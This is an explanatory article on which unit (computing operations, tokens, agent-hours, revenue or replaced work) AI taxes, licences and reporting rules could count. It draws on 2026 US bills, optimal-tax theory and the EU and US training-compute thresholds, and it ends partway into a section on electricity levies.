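# Units for measuring AI use in taxes, licences and reporting rules

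## What is counted when AI use is taxed, licensed or reported

A government that taxes, licenses or requires reports on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) has to choose a unit, meaning the quantity it will count. Fuel taxes are based on litres and payroll taxes on wages, but AI has no settled equivalent. Five candidates come up repeatedly: the computing operations that chips perform, the tokens (small pieces of text or other data) that a model reads and writes, the hours that automated agents run, the revenue that companies earn, and estimates of the human work that AI replaces.

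In the United States, the choice of what to count became a practical question in 2026. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, a House bill, would make large AI companies pay on the value of their tokens or on their revenue, whichever brings in more (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Representative Andrea Salinas wants to charge data centres for the electricity they use, and Senator Ron Wyden wants a share of data centre operators' revenue (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). Senator Bernie Sanders would have the government take half the shares of large AI companies (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's bill would levy digital advertising revenue, AI usage measured by generated data, and "excess profits" (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*,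 2026). All five sponsors caucus with the Democrats, but they disagree about what to count.

Some critics doubt that AI needs a unit of its own. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, asked in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) what counts as one robot, and how anyone would identify one token when data can be divided and rearranged endlessly. He would keep taxing income and consumption, which governments already know how to measure. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, replied in the same article that the corporate income tax already works badly for large multinationals, so a new instrument is necessary even if AI is nothing new. The disagreement turns on whether the gains from AI appear as income or consumption that existing taxes cover. An income tax collects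 little from a company that reports no profit, even if its models are widely used.

### From a chip to a payment

For example, when a bookkeeping firm uses an AI service to match a client's 400 invoices against the client's bank statements, four parties are involved. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use. The provider is the company that offers the model, and it rents machines from a cloud company. The client is the customer who pays for the finished books.

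The work happens on chips in the cloud company's data centre. Engineers call it inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, whereas training builds the model. Inference takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and its basic step is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or one multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two FLOP per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) that takes part, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 200 billion FLOP per token. No meter counts each operation, so engineers usually calculate the total from the chips' speed and running time, or from the size of the model and the amount of text.

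Text is counted in tokens, which are often parts of words. A program called a tokeniser cuts an invoice into tokens before the model reads it. Tokenisers differ between models, so the same invoice might come to 900 tokens on one service and 1,100 on another. The model then writes tokens of its own, including reasoning tokens, which it generates while working towards an answer and which are often hidden from the user.

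The service runs as an agent: a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. It opens the bank file, looks for a payment, records a match, finds that the total is wrong and tries again, and each step requires more inference. An agent-hour is one hour of running time for one agent, so three agents that share the invoices and run for 40 minutes each use two agent-hours. A rule would have to settle whether that total includes the minutes spent waiting for the bank's server.

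The AI finishes matching the invoices, which might have taken a person a day and a half. That time is the task substitution, meaning work done by AI that the firm would otherwise have paid someone to do. No machine records this figure, because it depends on what would have happened without the AI. If the firm had never intended to pay anyone for such a thorough check, the figure would be zero.

When a firm uses AI to do work for a client, the client pays the firm, the firm pays the AI provider, and the provider pays the cloud company. If a rule based on revenue doesn't specify which of these payments counts, the same work could be charged three times.

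| Unit | Where the reading arises | Who holds the record | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing operations | Chips in the data centre | Cloud company (chip time); provider (model size) | Electricity supplier, for power only |
| Tokens | Provider's servers | Provider | Deployer, if its bill lists tokens |
| Agent-hours | Software that runs the agent | Provider or deployer | Often nobody |
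| Revenue | Invoices and accounts | Seller | Buyer, auditor |
| Human work replaced | An estimate from payroll and timesheets | Deployer | Its workers, in part |

Supporters of a token tax rely heavily on the second row. Representative Greg Casar, the lead sponsor of the House bill, argued in an op-ed for The American Prospect that AI companies already track usage to work out what to charge their largest customers. That is true for customers who pay by the token, but bills for flat monthly subscriptions show no token count, so the provider's own log is the only record.

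The table also shows four separate parties, but often there are fewer. One company may own the data centre, run it and use its computing power for its own AI service. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), the white paper behind Wyden's plan, points out that such dealings are strictly internal, with no separately stated revenue to tax. With open-weight models, the company that made the model can drop out instead. Anyone can download these models' parameters and run them on their own machines, so once the bookkeeping firm has downloaded one, the company that made it sees no tokens and the firm holds every record. The House bill, as summarised in the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), shifts the tax to the company deploying such a model, if that company uses it to reduce workforce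 costs.

Even after lawmakers settle on a unit, they can collect the tax at several points. PYMNTS, a payments news site, described one version of an AI tax that data centre operators would pay and another that businesses and consumers would pay according to the tokens they use. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), an October list from Vanderbilt University, is the widest catalogue so far. It sorts the options into six groups: ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation and five general reforms. The payers would range from chip importers to employers and heirs. The list has fewer units than taxes because some taxes share a unit, such as gross receipts, which are used for both data centres and robots. None of the 34 headings mentions agent-hours.

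### Base, rate and threshold

A tax needs a base and a rate as well as a unit. The base is the total activity or value taxed, measured in the chosen unit, and the rate is the charge per unit. In Salinas's bill, the unit is the kilowatt-hour and the rate is one cent. Leddy reports that she expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies a base of 176 billion kilowatt-hours.

Her levy is a per-unit levy, which charges a fixed amount for each unit, while a percentage levy takes a share of a price or of sales. The two are easy to confuse when tokens are taxed. The official purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) is to tax "artificial intelligence token usage", but Osmonbekov reports that the starting rate on tokens is 2% of their value, which makes it a percentage levy. Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed a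 per-unit levy of a fraction of a cent for every unit of data that large AI companies process, though Bloomberg Government noted that he never specified the fraction.

Per-unit and percentage levies diverge when prices change. A provider that sells a trillion tokens in a year at $2 per million has $2 million in sales. It would owe $500,000 under a per-unit levy of 50 cents per million tokens, or $40,000 under a 2% levy on sales. If competition pushes the price down to 20 cents per million and volume stays the same, sales drop to $200,000. The percentage levy falls to $4,000, but the per-unit levy is still $500,000, two and a half times the provider's sales. Firms would also have a reason to reduce the number of tokens counted under a per-unit levy, or the price on the invoice under a percentage levy.

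Most of the proposals also have a threshold at which a duty or levy begins to apply, and the threshold need not use the same unit as the levy. Salinas would charge for energy used, but only at data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity, a measure of size. Under the Sanders bill in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies would pay in shares, but only if their annual gross receipts from AI business exceed $200 million. A dispute about the "unit" of such a bill can therefore be about both who is covered and how much they pay.

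### Payment, permission and reporting

The levies all use a unit to set a payment, so a measurement error changes the amount paid roughly in proportion to its size. A provider that leaves out a tenth of its tokens pays a tenth too little, and when an auditor finds the gap, the tax office can bill for the difference. The harm to competition is harder to correct if two firms do the same work but one pays less because its tokeniser or accounts produce a lower reading.

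A unit can also decide who needs permission. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to obtain a public charter. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress, and a smaller one would apply to a new federal authority. The unit is the company's value, which is not one of the usual five. Companies worth $990 million and $1.01 billion are practically the same business, yet they would face different bodies, and a single optimistic funding round could push a private company over the threshold. A refund could not correct a mistake afterwards, because an undervalued company would already have escaped the scrutiny lawmakers intended and done any harm, while a harmless company valued too highly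 would have had to wait for Congress. The framework, which is not yet a bill, also leaves "AI company" undefined, so a firm could dispute whether it is one before its value was even considered.

The third use is to decide who must report, and what. The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Mark Warner, would make data centre operators report their electricity and water use. A wrong figure in such a report takes no money from anyone that year, but it can do harm later if lawmakers use it to set a rate or a threshold, and by then the harm may be hard to trace. Unlike taxes, reporting rules can ask for several units side by side, because nobody has to combine them into one sum. They can also use rougher units. Osmonbekov writes that a bill co-introduced by Representative Sara Jacobs would have large employers and federal agencies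 disclose AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. An employer's own judgement of which layoffs AI caused is tolerable as a statistic, but taxing employers on it would give them a reason to attribute layoffs to other causes.

### Four tests of a unit

Whatever its legal use, a unit has to pass four tests, and the five candidates fail them in different places.

An outsider can check a record of AI use most easily when two parties with opposed interests each hold a copy, as a buyer and a seller do with an invoice, or an electricity supplier and a data centre do with a meter reading. Token counts come from the provider. The deployer may see the total on its bill, but it cannot recount reasoning tokens that it never saw. For agent-hours, there may be no second copy, particularly where a firm runs agents on its own machines.

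*Can a firm lower the reading without changing what it does?* A tokeniser that cuts text into longer pieces yields fewer tokens for the same invoice. A company that brings its data centre and its AI service under one roof makes the revenue between them vanish. Wyden's staff propose to meet the second trick with a deemed minimum: for the largest operators and customers, the tax office would add up a portion of the cost of a data centre's assets, its yearly running expenses and a profit markup, and would tax the result if it exceeded the actual receipts. That closes one gap by bringing in another quantity, cost, which needs checking in its turn. Relocation is harder to deal with. The staff paper leaves open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers, though it does already provide for data centres in space. (By 23 October Wyden had released draft legislative text, according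 to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).)

One test of a unit is whether it follows the harm or gain at issue. Most units are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something harder to measure. Virginia chose an electricity surtax for data centres, which TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) calls a tax on a "reasonable proxy" for the costs that critics attribute to running them. Electricity use seems the right proxy for strain on the power grid, but it would be a poor one for lost jobs, since an agent that displaces a bookkeeper and a program that makes joke videos can draw the same power. Applying the test requires knowing what the rule is for, and Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that the debate went straight to "which tax?"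 before settling that.

The meaning of a unit can change as models improve. A capable agent can do work in an hour that an older agent could never finish. A better model may need fewer tokens for the same task, or more if it reasons at length, and as prices fall, a dollar of revenue represents more AI use. Lawmakers can write a correction into the rule. Under the Sanders bill, a company counts as selling AI services if its model took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, and the bill would require the Treasury Secretary to adjust that figure every year as training methods become more efficient. If a new method produced an equally capable model with half the operations, the threshold would presumably have to fall by half. The bill gives no formula for judging when two models are equally capable, so the yearly adjustment would depend on measuring capability, which is harder than counting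 operations.

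## How the purpose of a levy determines its unit

Governments might tax AI to put a price on harm, to redistribute gains or to pay for oversight. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, separate these purposes because each calls for a different tax base. A levy that prices harm should fall on the harmful activity itself, or the nearest measurable proxy, at a rate that approximates the damage one more unit causes. Payers must also be able to reduce the number of units, or the levy will not change their behaviour. A redistributive levy need not be tied to individual harmful acts and can fall on profits, revenue or unusually high returns, depending on where the gains go. A levy for oversight should fall on whatever creates work for regulators, such as very large training runs or high-risk uses.

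Residents near data centres complain of rising electricity bills, and a tax meant to address this could use either of two units. A tax per kilowatt-hour encourages a data centre to use less power. But uncertain demand is also part of the problem. Utilities build for the demand they expect, and when data centres use less than that, regulators may let the utilities recover the cost from households. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on reserved capacity would encourage steadier, more predictable demand. Ohio's utilities commission took a similar approach without a tax. It requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

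A levy meant to reduce harm works when people do less of the harmful activity, but a levy meant to raise money needs a base that payers can't easily shrink. Casar hopes a token tax will do both. In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), he would spend the revenue on a jobs programme, and he calls slower AI adoption "a feature as much as a bug". If the tax slowed adoption sharply, it would raise less for the programme, though fewer people would presumably need the jobs.

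Oversight is cheap by comparison. For fiscal 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office. The centre's parent agency requested $73 million for 2027, partly to expand it. Raising $73 million from the 176 billion kilowatt-hours that Salinas would tax would require a charge of about 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with her one cent. Few companies would restructure to avoid a charge that small, so a government could accept an imprecise unit. Tobacco regulation is a precedent, since fees on manufacturers help to pay for the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of their products.

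Faivre and Cen doubt that some harms should be taxed. A charge for discriminating against job applicants or leaking private records would imply that a company may do these things if it pays, however accurately the harm was measured.

### One rate for unequal harms

Suppose that a government wants to price harm but can count only tokens. A thousand tokens might help a student revise, add a junk review to a shopping site, or help someone defraud a pensioner. The economist Peter Diamond worked out the best single charge for this kind of problem, with crowded facilities in mind. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, showed that it is an average of the harms, weighted by how strongly each use responds to price:

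*t* = Σ(*h*<sub>i</sub>*s*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ*s*<sub>i</sub>

Here *t* is the charge per unit, *h*<sub>i</sub> is the harm per unit in use *i*, and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the number of units of that use that disappear when the charge rises by one cent. Each of those units would have caused harm *h*<sub>i</sub>, but it was also worth about *t* more to its user than it cost to supply, because the user had been willing to pay the charge. Society therefore gains *h*<sub>i</sub> − *t* on each one, which is a loss if the harm is smaller than the charge. At the best rate, a further increase brings no net gain, so Σ(*h*<sub>i</sub> − *t*)*s*<sub>i</sub> = 0, which rearranges to the formula.

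Suppose the student's use causes no harm, the reviewer's causes 1 cent of harm per thousand tokens and the fraudster's causes 11 cents, and all three uses respond equally to price. The best single rate is then the average, (0 + 1 + 11) / 3, or 4 cents per thousand tokens. At that rate the student pays 4 cents despite causing no harm, the reviewer pays four times the harm caused, and the fraudster pays just over a third of the harm caused.

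The weights can matter as much as the harms. If the fraudster responds to price only a tenth as strongly as the others, the calculation becomes (0 + 1 + 1.1) / 2.1, and the best rate drops to 1 cent. Fraud is as harmful as before, but a higher rate would mostly drive away students. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to curb serious misuse with a token tax, because people who expect to make a lot of money from a crime probably care least about a few cents. (Diamond's simple average also assumes that demand depends only on price. He gives a different rule for cases where it depends on crowding too, as it might if an AI service ran faster once other users left.)

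### How much of the harm a proxy can reach

In the example, the best single rate, 4 cents, still removes 39% of the welfare loss that perfectly matched charges would remove, if demand for each use responds to price in a straight line and by the same amount. The loss on a use then grows with the square of the gap between its charge and its harm, because doubling the gap doubles both the number of units that people wrongly buy or forgo and the average loss on each. With no levy, the gaps are 0, 1 and 11, and their squares add up to 122. At 4 cents, the gaps are 4, 3 and 7, and their squares add up to 74.

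The charge can recover some of the remaining 74 only if it varies with something that officials can observe. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, found a simple way to calculate how much such a charge would recover. An analyst records the true harm from each good and the quantity that the levy counts, then fits a straight line to the data by ordinary regression. Under certain conditions, that line is the best levy available, and its R-squared, the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for, equals the share of the possible welfare gain that the levy achieves. That gain is measured from a flat charge at the right average level, so a levy with an R-squared of zero does no better than the flat 4 cents, though it is still better than no levy.

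In the 2018 working-paper version, Jacobsen and colleagues applied this to American fuel-economy rules, which treat two car models with the same rating alike. Lifetime emissions also depend on how far people drive a car before scrapping it, which varies a lot between models. The R-squared was 0.29, so the rules achieved only about 29% of the gain from pricing each model's lifetime emissions. Noise in the laboratory ratings reduced the gain much less. A policy based on an older, noisier test still achieved more than 95% of the possible gain. If AI is similar, random error in a token meter would matter far less than ignoring what people use the tokens for.

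In a levy on tokens, the goods could be kinds of job. Suppose three jobs cause 0, 1 and 11 cents of harm. If they use 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens respectively, the R-squared between harm and tokens is 0.82. If they use 5,000, 3,000 and 4,000, it is below 0.01, and charging by the token is hardly better than charging a flat 4 cents a job.

A real token tax would do worse than the first of those figures suggests. The best linear tax charges 5.5 cents per thousand tokens and refunds 18 cents on every job, which no legislature is likely to enact. Without the refund, the best per-unit levy is 1.18 cents per thousand tokens, which recovers only 29% of the gap.

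The R-squared result holds only under demanding conditions. The harm from each good must not depend on the levy, demand must respond linearly to price, and the errors in the levy must be unrelated both to how strongly buyers respond and to which goods they would switch to. If buyers of the harmful goods respond less than others, the analyst has to weight each good by its price response. When there is nothing observable to vary the charge by, the weighted regression gives Diamond's average. Jacobsen and colleagues also assume that technology does not change. If a provider responds to a token tax by changing its tokeniser, the token counts change but the harm does not, so an R-squared from last year's data could be badly out of date. However, the calculation needs harm estimates only for a sample of jobs, and a government could commission such a study before choosing a unit.

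### Raising money without distorting production

If the aim is revenue, the main question is who is using the AI. A family that plans a holiday with a chatbot is making final use of it, because the family consumes the result. An accountant who prepares the family's tax return with AI is making intermediate use of it, because the AI helps to produce a service for sale. *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (Diamond and Mirrlees, 1971) gives the classic argument for taxing final use but not intermediate use.

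Suppose preparing the return costs $100 with a clerk and $90 with AI. A $15 tax on the tokens raises the cost of the AI method to $105, so the accountant goes back to the clerk. The treasury collects nothing, and preparing the return uses $10 more of society's resources than necessary. A $15 tax on the finished return would raise $15 whichever method the accountant chose, provided the family still bought the return.

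The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best possible tax system left the economy producing less than it could. The government could then slightly lower the price of something that households buy but don't sell, such as electricity, and the spare capacity would meet the extra demand. Some people would be better off and nobody would be worse off, so the original system wasn't the best possible.

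Diamond and Mirrlees's proof assumes that the government can tax every consumer good at any rate, that any pure profits go to the state, and that production does not directly harm consumers. Because it assumes no direct harm, the theorem is not an argument against a levy that prices pollution or fraud. Diamond and Mirrlees also did not expect their conclusion to hold where a government's power to tax goods is limited.

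In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) apply this reasoning to AI and also leave aside taxes meant to price harm. A compute tax, which is charged on computing hardware or its capacity, falls on capital because firms use the hardware to produce other things. A token tax on final use falls on consumption. While people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood favour a token tax that exempts businesses, and would turn to compute taxes only if consumption taxes ran into practical limits.

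One argument for a new source of revenue is that AI may shrink the share of income that goes to workers. In a model used to support this argument, a tax on labour can raise at most (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)) of output, where α is capital's share of income and ε is how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a fall in labour's share from 60% to 20% would lower that maximum from about 46% of output to 18%.

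The advice changes if AI systems come to absorb most output as well as produce it. Output would then go into more data centres and power plants, and little would reach households, where a consumption tax could apply. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly. They compare this to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. A compute tax, which they would mostly avoid today, would become a main source of revenue.

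In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on an earlier draft, Weinzierl (2025) finds this final stage less of a break than it looks. He notes that most countries already tax capital and that doing so may help the public accept the economic system as legitimate. He doubts that taxing AI systems would mean much if humans no longer controlled them. That seems right, and the choice of unit would hardly matter by then. The business exemption is the more pressing part of Korinek and Lockwood's advice for a law that Congress might pass soon.

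### Whether to exempt business use

In a companion article for the Brookings Institution, *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood would apply token taxes to consumer chatbots but not to AI used in manufacturing or research. A student using a chatbot would therefore pay the tax, while a firm that had replaced its bookkeepers with AI would not. Casar wants nearly the reverse, with a higher rate for large corporations than for individuals. Bill Gates has also called for taxes on tokens and robots because the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

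Casar bases his argument on payroll taxes, which an employer stops paying for a worker replaced with AI. He calls this a tax break for automation. Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem gives a partial answer. A wage tax, like a sales tax, applies to transactions between households and firms, so a government can tax wages, leave other inputs untaxed and still have efficient production. But this offers little to a bookkeeper who has lost her job, because the theorem assumes that the state has already done the best it can with other taxes and benefits, and in practice it may do much less.

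Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge the point, citing work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz which found that when redistribution is costly, a government does better to discourage technology that replaces workers, even if this reduces efficiency. They extend the finding to compute and token taxes. The disagreement over the exemption is therefore largely about whether it is cheaper to compensate displaced workers or to slow their displacement. The case for slowing it is strongest early on, because Korinek and Stiglitz found that steering technology towards helping workers achieves little once labour has lost most of its market value.

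Even if Casar is right about the aim, taxing tokens is a doubtful way to achieve it. A bookkeeper who uses AI to check her own work might use as many tokens as an AI agent that replaces her. Both uses are intermediate, so lifting the business exemption would tax them alike and bring back Diamond's problem of one rate for unequal harms. Faivre and Cen suggest exempting AI that assists workers, but officials would then have to distinguish assistance from replacement, the judgement that a token count was supposed to avoid.

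The business exemption has a weakness in the United States. In a country with a broad value-added tax, AI that a business uses is still taxed indirectly, because its contribution is part of the price that the final customer pays tax on. Korinek and Lockwood note that consumption taxes play only a minor role at the federal level in America, though states levy sales taxes. A federal token tax with a business exemption would tax the family's use of a chatbot but not the accountant's use of AI, and no federal sales tax on the finished return would make up the difference. Officials would also have to separate business customers from consumers, even though someone like a freelance bookkeeper may do all her paid work on a consumer subscription.

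### The case against any AI-specific levy

Some opponents would not base a tax on the amount of AI used at all. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* that a tax on tokens, compute or automation charges firms more as they use more AI to become productive. It compares a compute tax to taxing tractors during the agricultural revolution, and Korinek and Lockwood make a similar comparison with steel. (Korinek holds an unpaid advisory position at Anthropic, an AI company, which had no input into the analysis.) ITIF expects small firms to suffer most, since large technology companies can absorb higher costs. Exempting small AI providers would not fix that, because a small business may buy its AI from a large provider that passes the tax on.

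ITIF also doubts that governments face a revenue crisis. In its model, labour's share of income starts at 57%, and tax revenue drops below the previous year's level only if that share falls to 52% within a single year. For the tax base to keep weakening over a decade, the share would have to fall to about 21%, which ITIF considers too extreme to plan for. Korinek and Lockwood study the extreme case, in which labour's share approaches zero. The two sides disagree more about what is likely to happen than about tax theory, and both would rather tax consumption broadly than charge businesses for using AI.

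If the aim is only to tax consumption, it isn't clear why anyone needs to count tokens, since a sales tax can take a percentage of the price of a chatbot subscription. A token count would be useful mainly where consumers pay nothing, as with a chatbot funded by advertising.

The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group, is concerned about inequality and therefore focuses on taxing profits and capital. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) recommends that Congress "at minimum" strengthen the taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, and end rules that favour machines over workers. In its example, a business spends $500,000 either on a machine or on an employee's wages over ten years. It can deduct the whole cost of the machine in the first year, a rule known as full expensing, but it deducts the wages as it pays them. At the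 federal corporate rate of 21%, either deduction saves $105,000 in total, but receiving the full saving in the first year is worth about $20,000 more at 5% interest.

The advantage of full expensing goes to whoever buys the machine. A bookkeeping firm that rents AI by the token deducts each bill much as it would deduct wages, so it benefits only if the cloud company passes on some of its saving. Ending full expensing would raise the cost of AI by making data centres more expensive.

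Korinek and Lockwood would object to part of this. They want to tax rents, meaning returns above what was needed to attract the investment, but not the normal return while people remain the main consumers. In theory, full expensing without interest deductions does this. But they agree with ITEP that it is a problem when a company can expense a machine and also deduct the interest on the loan that paid for it, because the two deductions together can turn the tax on the investment into a subsidy. Limiting this combination would not require a definition of AI.

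Casar objects to relying on profits because employers may dismiss workers before AI companies earn any. But the employers' own profits should rise when they cut their wage bills, and a corporate tax applies to those profits unless competition forces employers to pass the savings on to customers. A profits tax does far less to charge companies for the harm their AI causes. A provider pays the same tax on each dollar of profit whether it serves the fraudster or the student, so the tax gives it no reason to turn the fraudster away. ITEP therefore leaves room for separate taxes on AI's harms, including a charge on the electricity that data centres use.

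## Computing operations, chip-hours and electricity

ITEP would allow a charge on data centre electricity, which is the roughest of three measures of computing. An official could also estimate the number of operations from the size of a model and the number of tokens, or calculate it from the time the chips spent running.

### Three readings of one job

Written as a formula, the rule of thumb for inference is:

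FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Only active parameters count, because many large models use just a fraction of their parameters on each token. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. The computer runs the text forward through the model, as in inference, then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) therefore approximates training arithmetic as 6 × parameters × tokens.

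Suppose the bookkeeping firm's 400 invoices take two million tokens to process, including everything the agent rereads and retries, and the model has 100 billion active parameters. The job then takes about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. Providers usually keep the size of a closed model secret, so the firm can't calculate this even if its bill lists the tokens.

The formula also undercounts work on long texts, because a model compares each new token with the ones before it. According to a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites, this extra work is small only if the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). For a model with a width of 10,000, a text of 120,000 tokens would roughly double the arithmetic. An agent working with a year of bank statements could reach that length, although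 some newer designs reduce the extra work. The Commission's footnote compares the length of the text with the number of parameters instead of the width. This looks like a mistake, since almost any model would meet that condition.

Chip-hours provide another way to estimate operations. The Commission multiplies the number of chips by their running time in seconds, their peak speed and their utilisation, the share of peak speed they actually reach. A chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, would finish the invoices in about 17 minutes. The cloud company and its customer both have a record of the running time, and the chip's maker publishes the peak speed, but utilisation is less certain. At 20% utilisation the same job would take 34 minutes, and an inspector who assumed 40% would record twice the true number of operations.

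In one of its worked examples, the Commission takes a figure of 370,000 chip-hours from a model's published documentation and assumes 50% utilisation. It accepts any method that a provider judges accurate to within 30%. That may be accurate enough for a threshold, because the largest models use many times more computing than ordinary ones, but a tax bill of $10 million would be uncertain by $3 million in either direction.

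A cloud bill for chip-hours doesn't show whether the customer trained a model, ran one or rendered a film. Even the provider may struggle to separate training from inference. If a company generates 100 pieces of private text with a model and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computing behind all 100 as training, though generating the text is inference. A levy on inference alone would give providers a reason to describe as much of their work as possible as training.

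The third reading comes from the electricity meter. If the chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, processing the invoices uses about a third of a kilowatt-hour. This reading is the easiest to check, because the electricity company has its own record. But the meter covers everything in the building, including email, video and banking. Faivre and Cen point out that even a perfect breakdown by program would leave hard cases. An ordinary search engine produces data that companies later use to train AI, so some of its electricity might count as AI-related.

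### The laws that count training

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Providers of such models have extra duties, including maintaining cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them for not complying. The Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission raised this threshold from 10<sup>22</sup> after a consultation, and called training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one for now.

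The higher figure is becoming outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament, and an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review among the year's priorities, but Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to an update. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10<sup>25</sup> as the figure in force.

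American thresholds are ten times higher. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with large revenues. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also starts from 10<sup>26</sup>. Both states took the number from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report on models above that threshold until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order also required owners of computing clusters to report any that could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which would take about 100,000 of the chips in the invoice example.

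Ansari compared the EU Act, the revoked order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none ties any duty to the computing used for inference. Lawmakers had good reasons to start with training. A few large laboratories did it in a few very long runs, so regulators had few companies to watch. A training run also ends before the public can use the model, and its total stays the same however many people use the model afterwards. Lawmakers could therefore regulate a handful of models and leave the rest alone. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes this as a way to regulate dangerous objects instead of dangerous uses.

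### What longer reasoning does to a training threshold

That line depends on training being the main source of a model's ability. A model can also do better if it reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and picks the best, and neither requires further training. Ord draws on earlier research suggesting that ten times more computing at inference often helps as much as three to ten times more in training. He offers a rough conversion, in which an order of magnitude means a factor of ten:

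Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and then given 10,000 times the usual computing for each task would perform like one trained with almost 10<sup>27</sup>. Its training computing would be well below every threshold in force, but it would have the abilities of a model above all of them.

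The conversion works better for some tasks than others. Ord expects extra reasoning to help most with tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or that would take a person a long time. He also notes that many methods stop improving beyond some amount of computing. But when he wrote, OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model without reaching a plateau.

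In work cited by Ansari, Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways a developer can stay under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, or relying on heavy inference. The first three involve some new training that a regulator might count, but heavy inference involves none.

The obvious fix is to count inference as well, but it is hard to decide which computing to add up. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of what a model can do, and cites a report that it takes about four times as much computing as training. Suppose a popular chatbot has only 10 billion active parameters but processes 10 trillion tokens a day. It would use 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a day and pass 10<sup>25</sup> in 50 days, without becoming any more capable. A limit on total computing would therefore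 pick out popular models. A limit on computing per task would be closer to Ord's concern, but only the provider could measure it, and the same model might be above the limit at one time of day and below it at another.

Ord suggests a compromise, with a lower training threshold, perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. Regulators could still count operations once per model. However, they would have two thresholds instead of one clear one, they would have to judge which models can make good use of long reasoning, and the rules would cover far more models.

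A levy on use doesn't have this problem, because it is meant to grow with use. If most computing now happens at inference, a levy that counts inference covers most of the activity. The shift towards inference, which has made training thresholds less effective, has strengthened the case for counting computing in use.

### Electricity levies

No government in the examples above taxes FLOP. Virginia taxes the electricity that data centres use, and Salinas wants Congress to tax it nationally.

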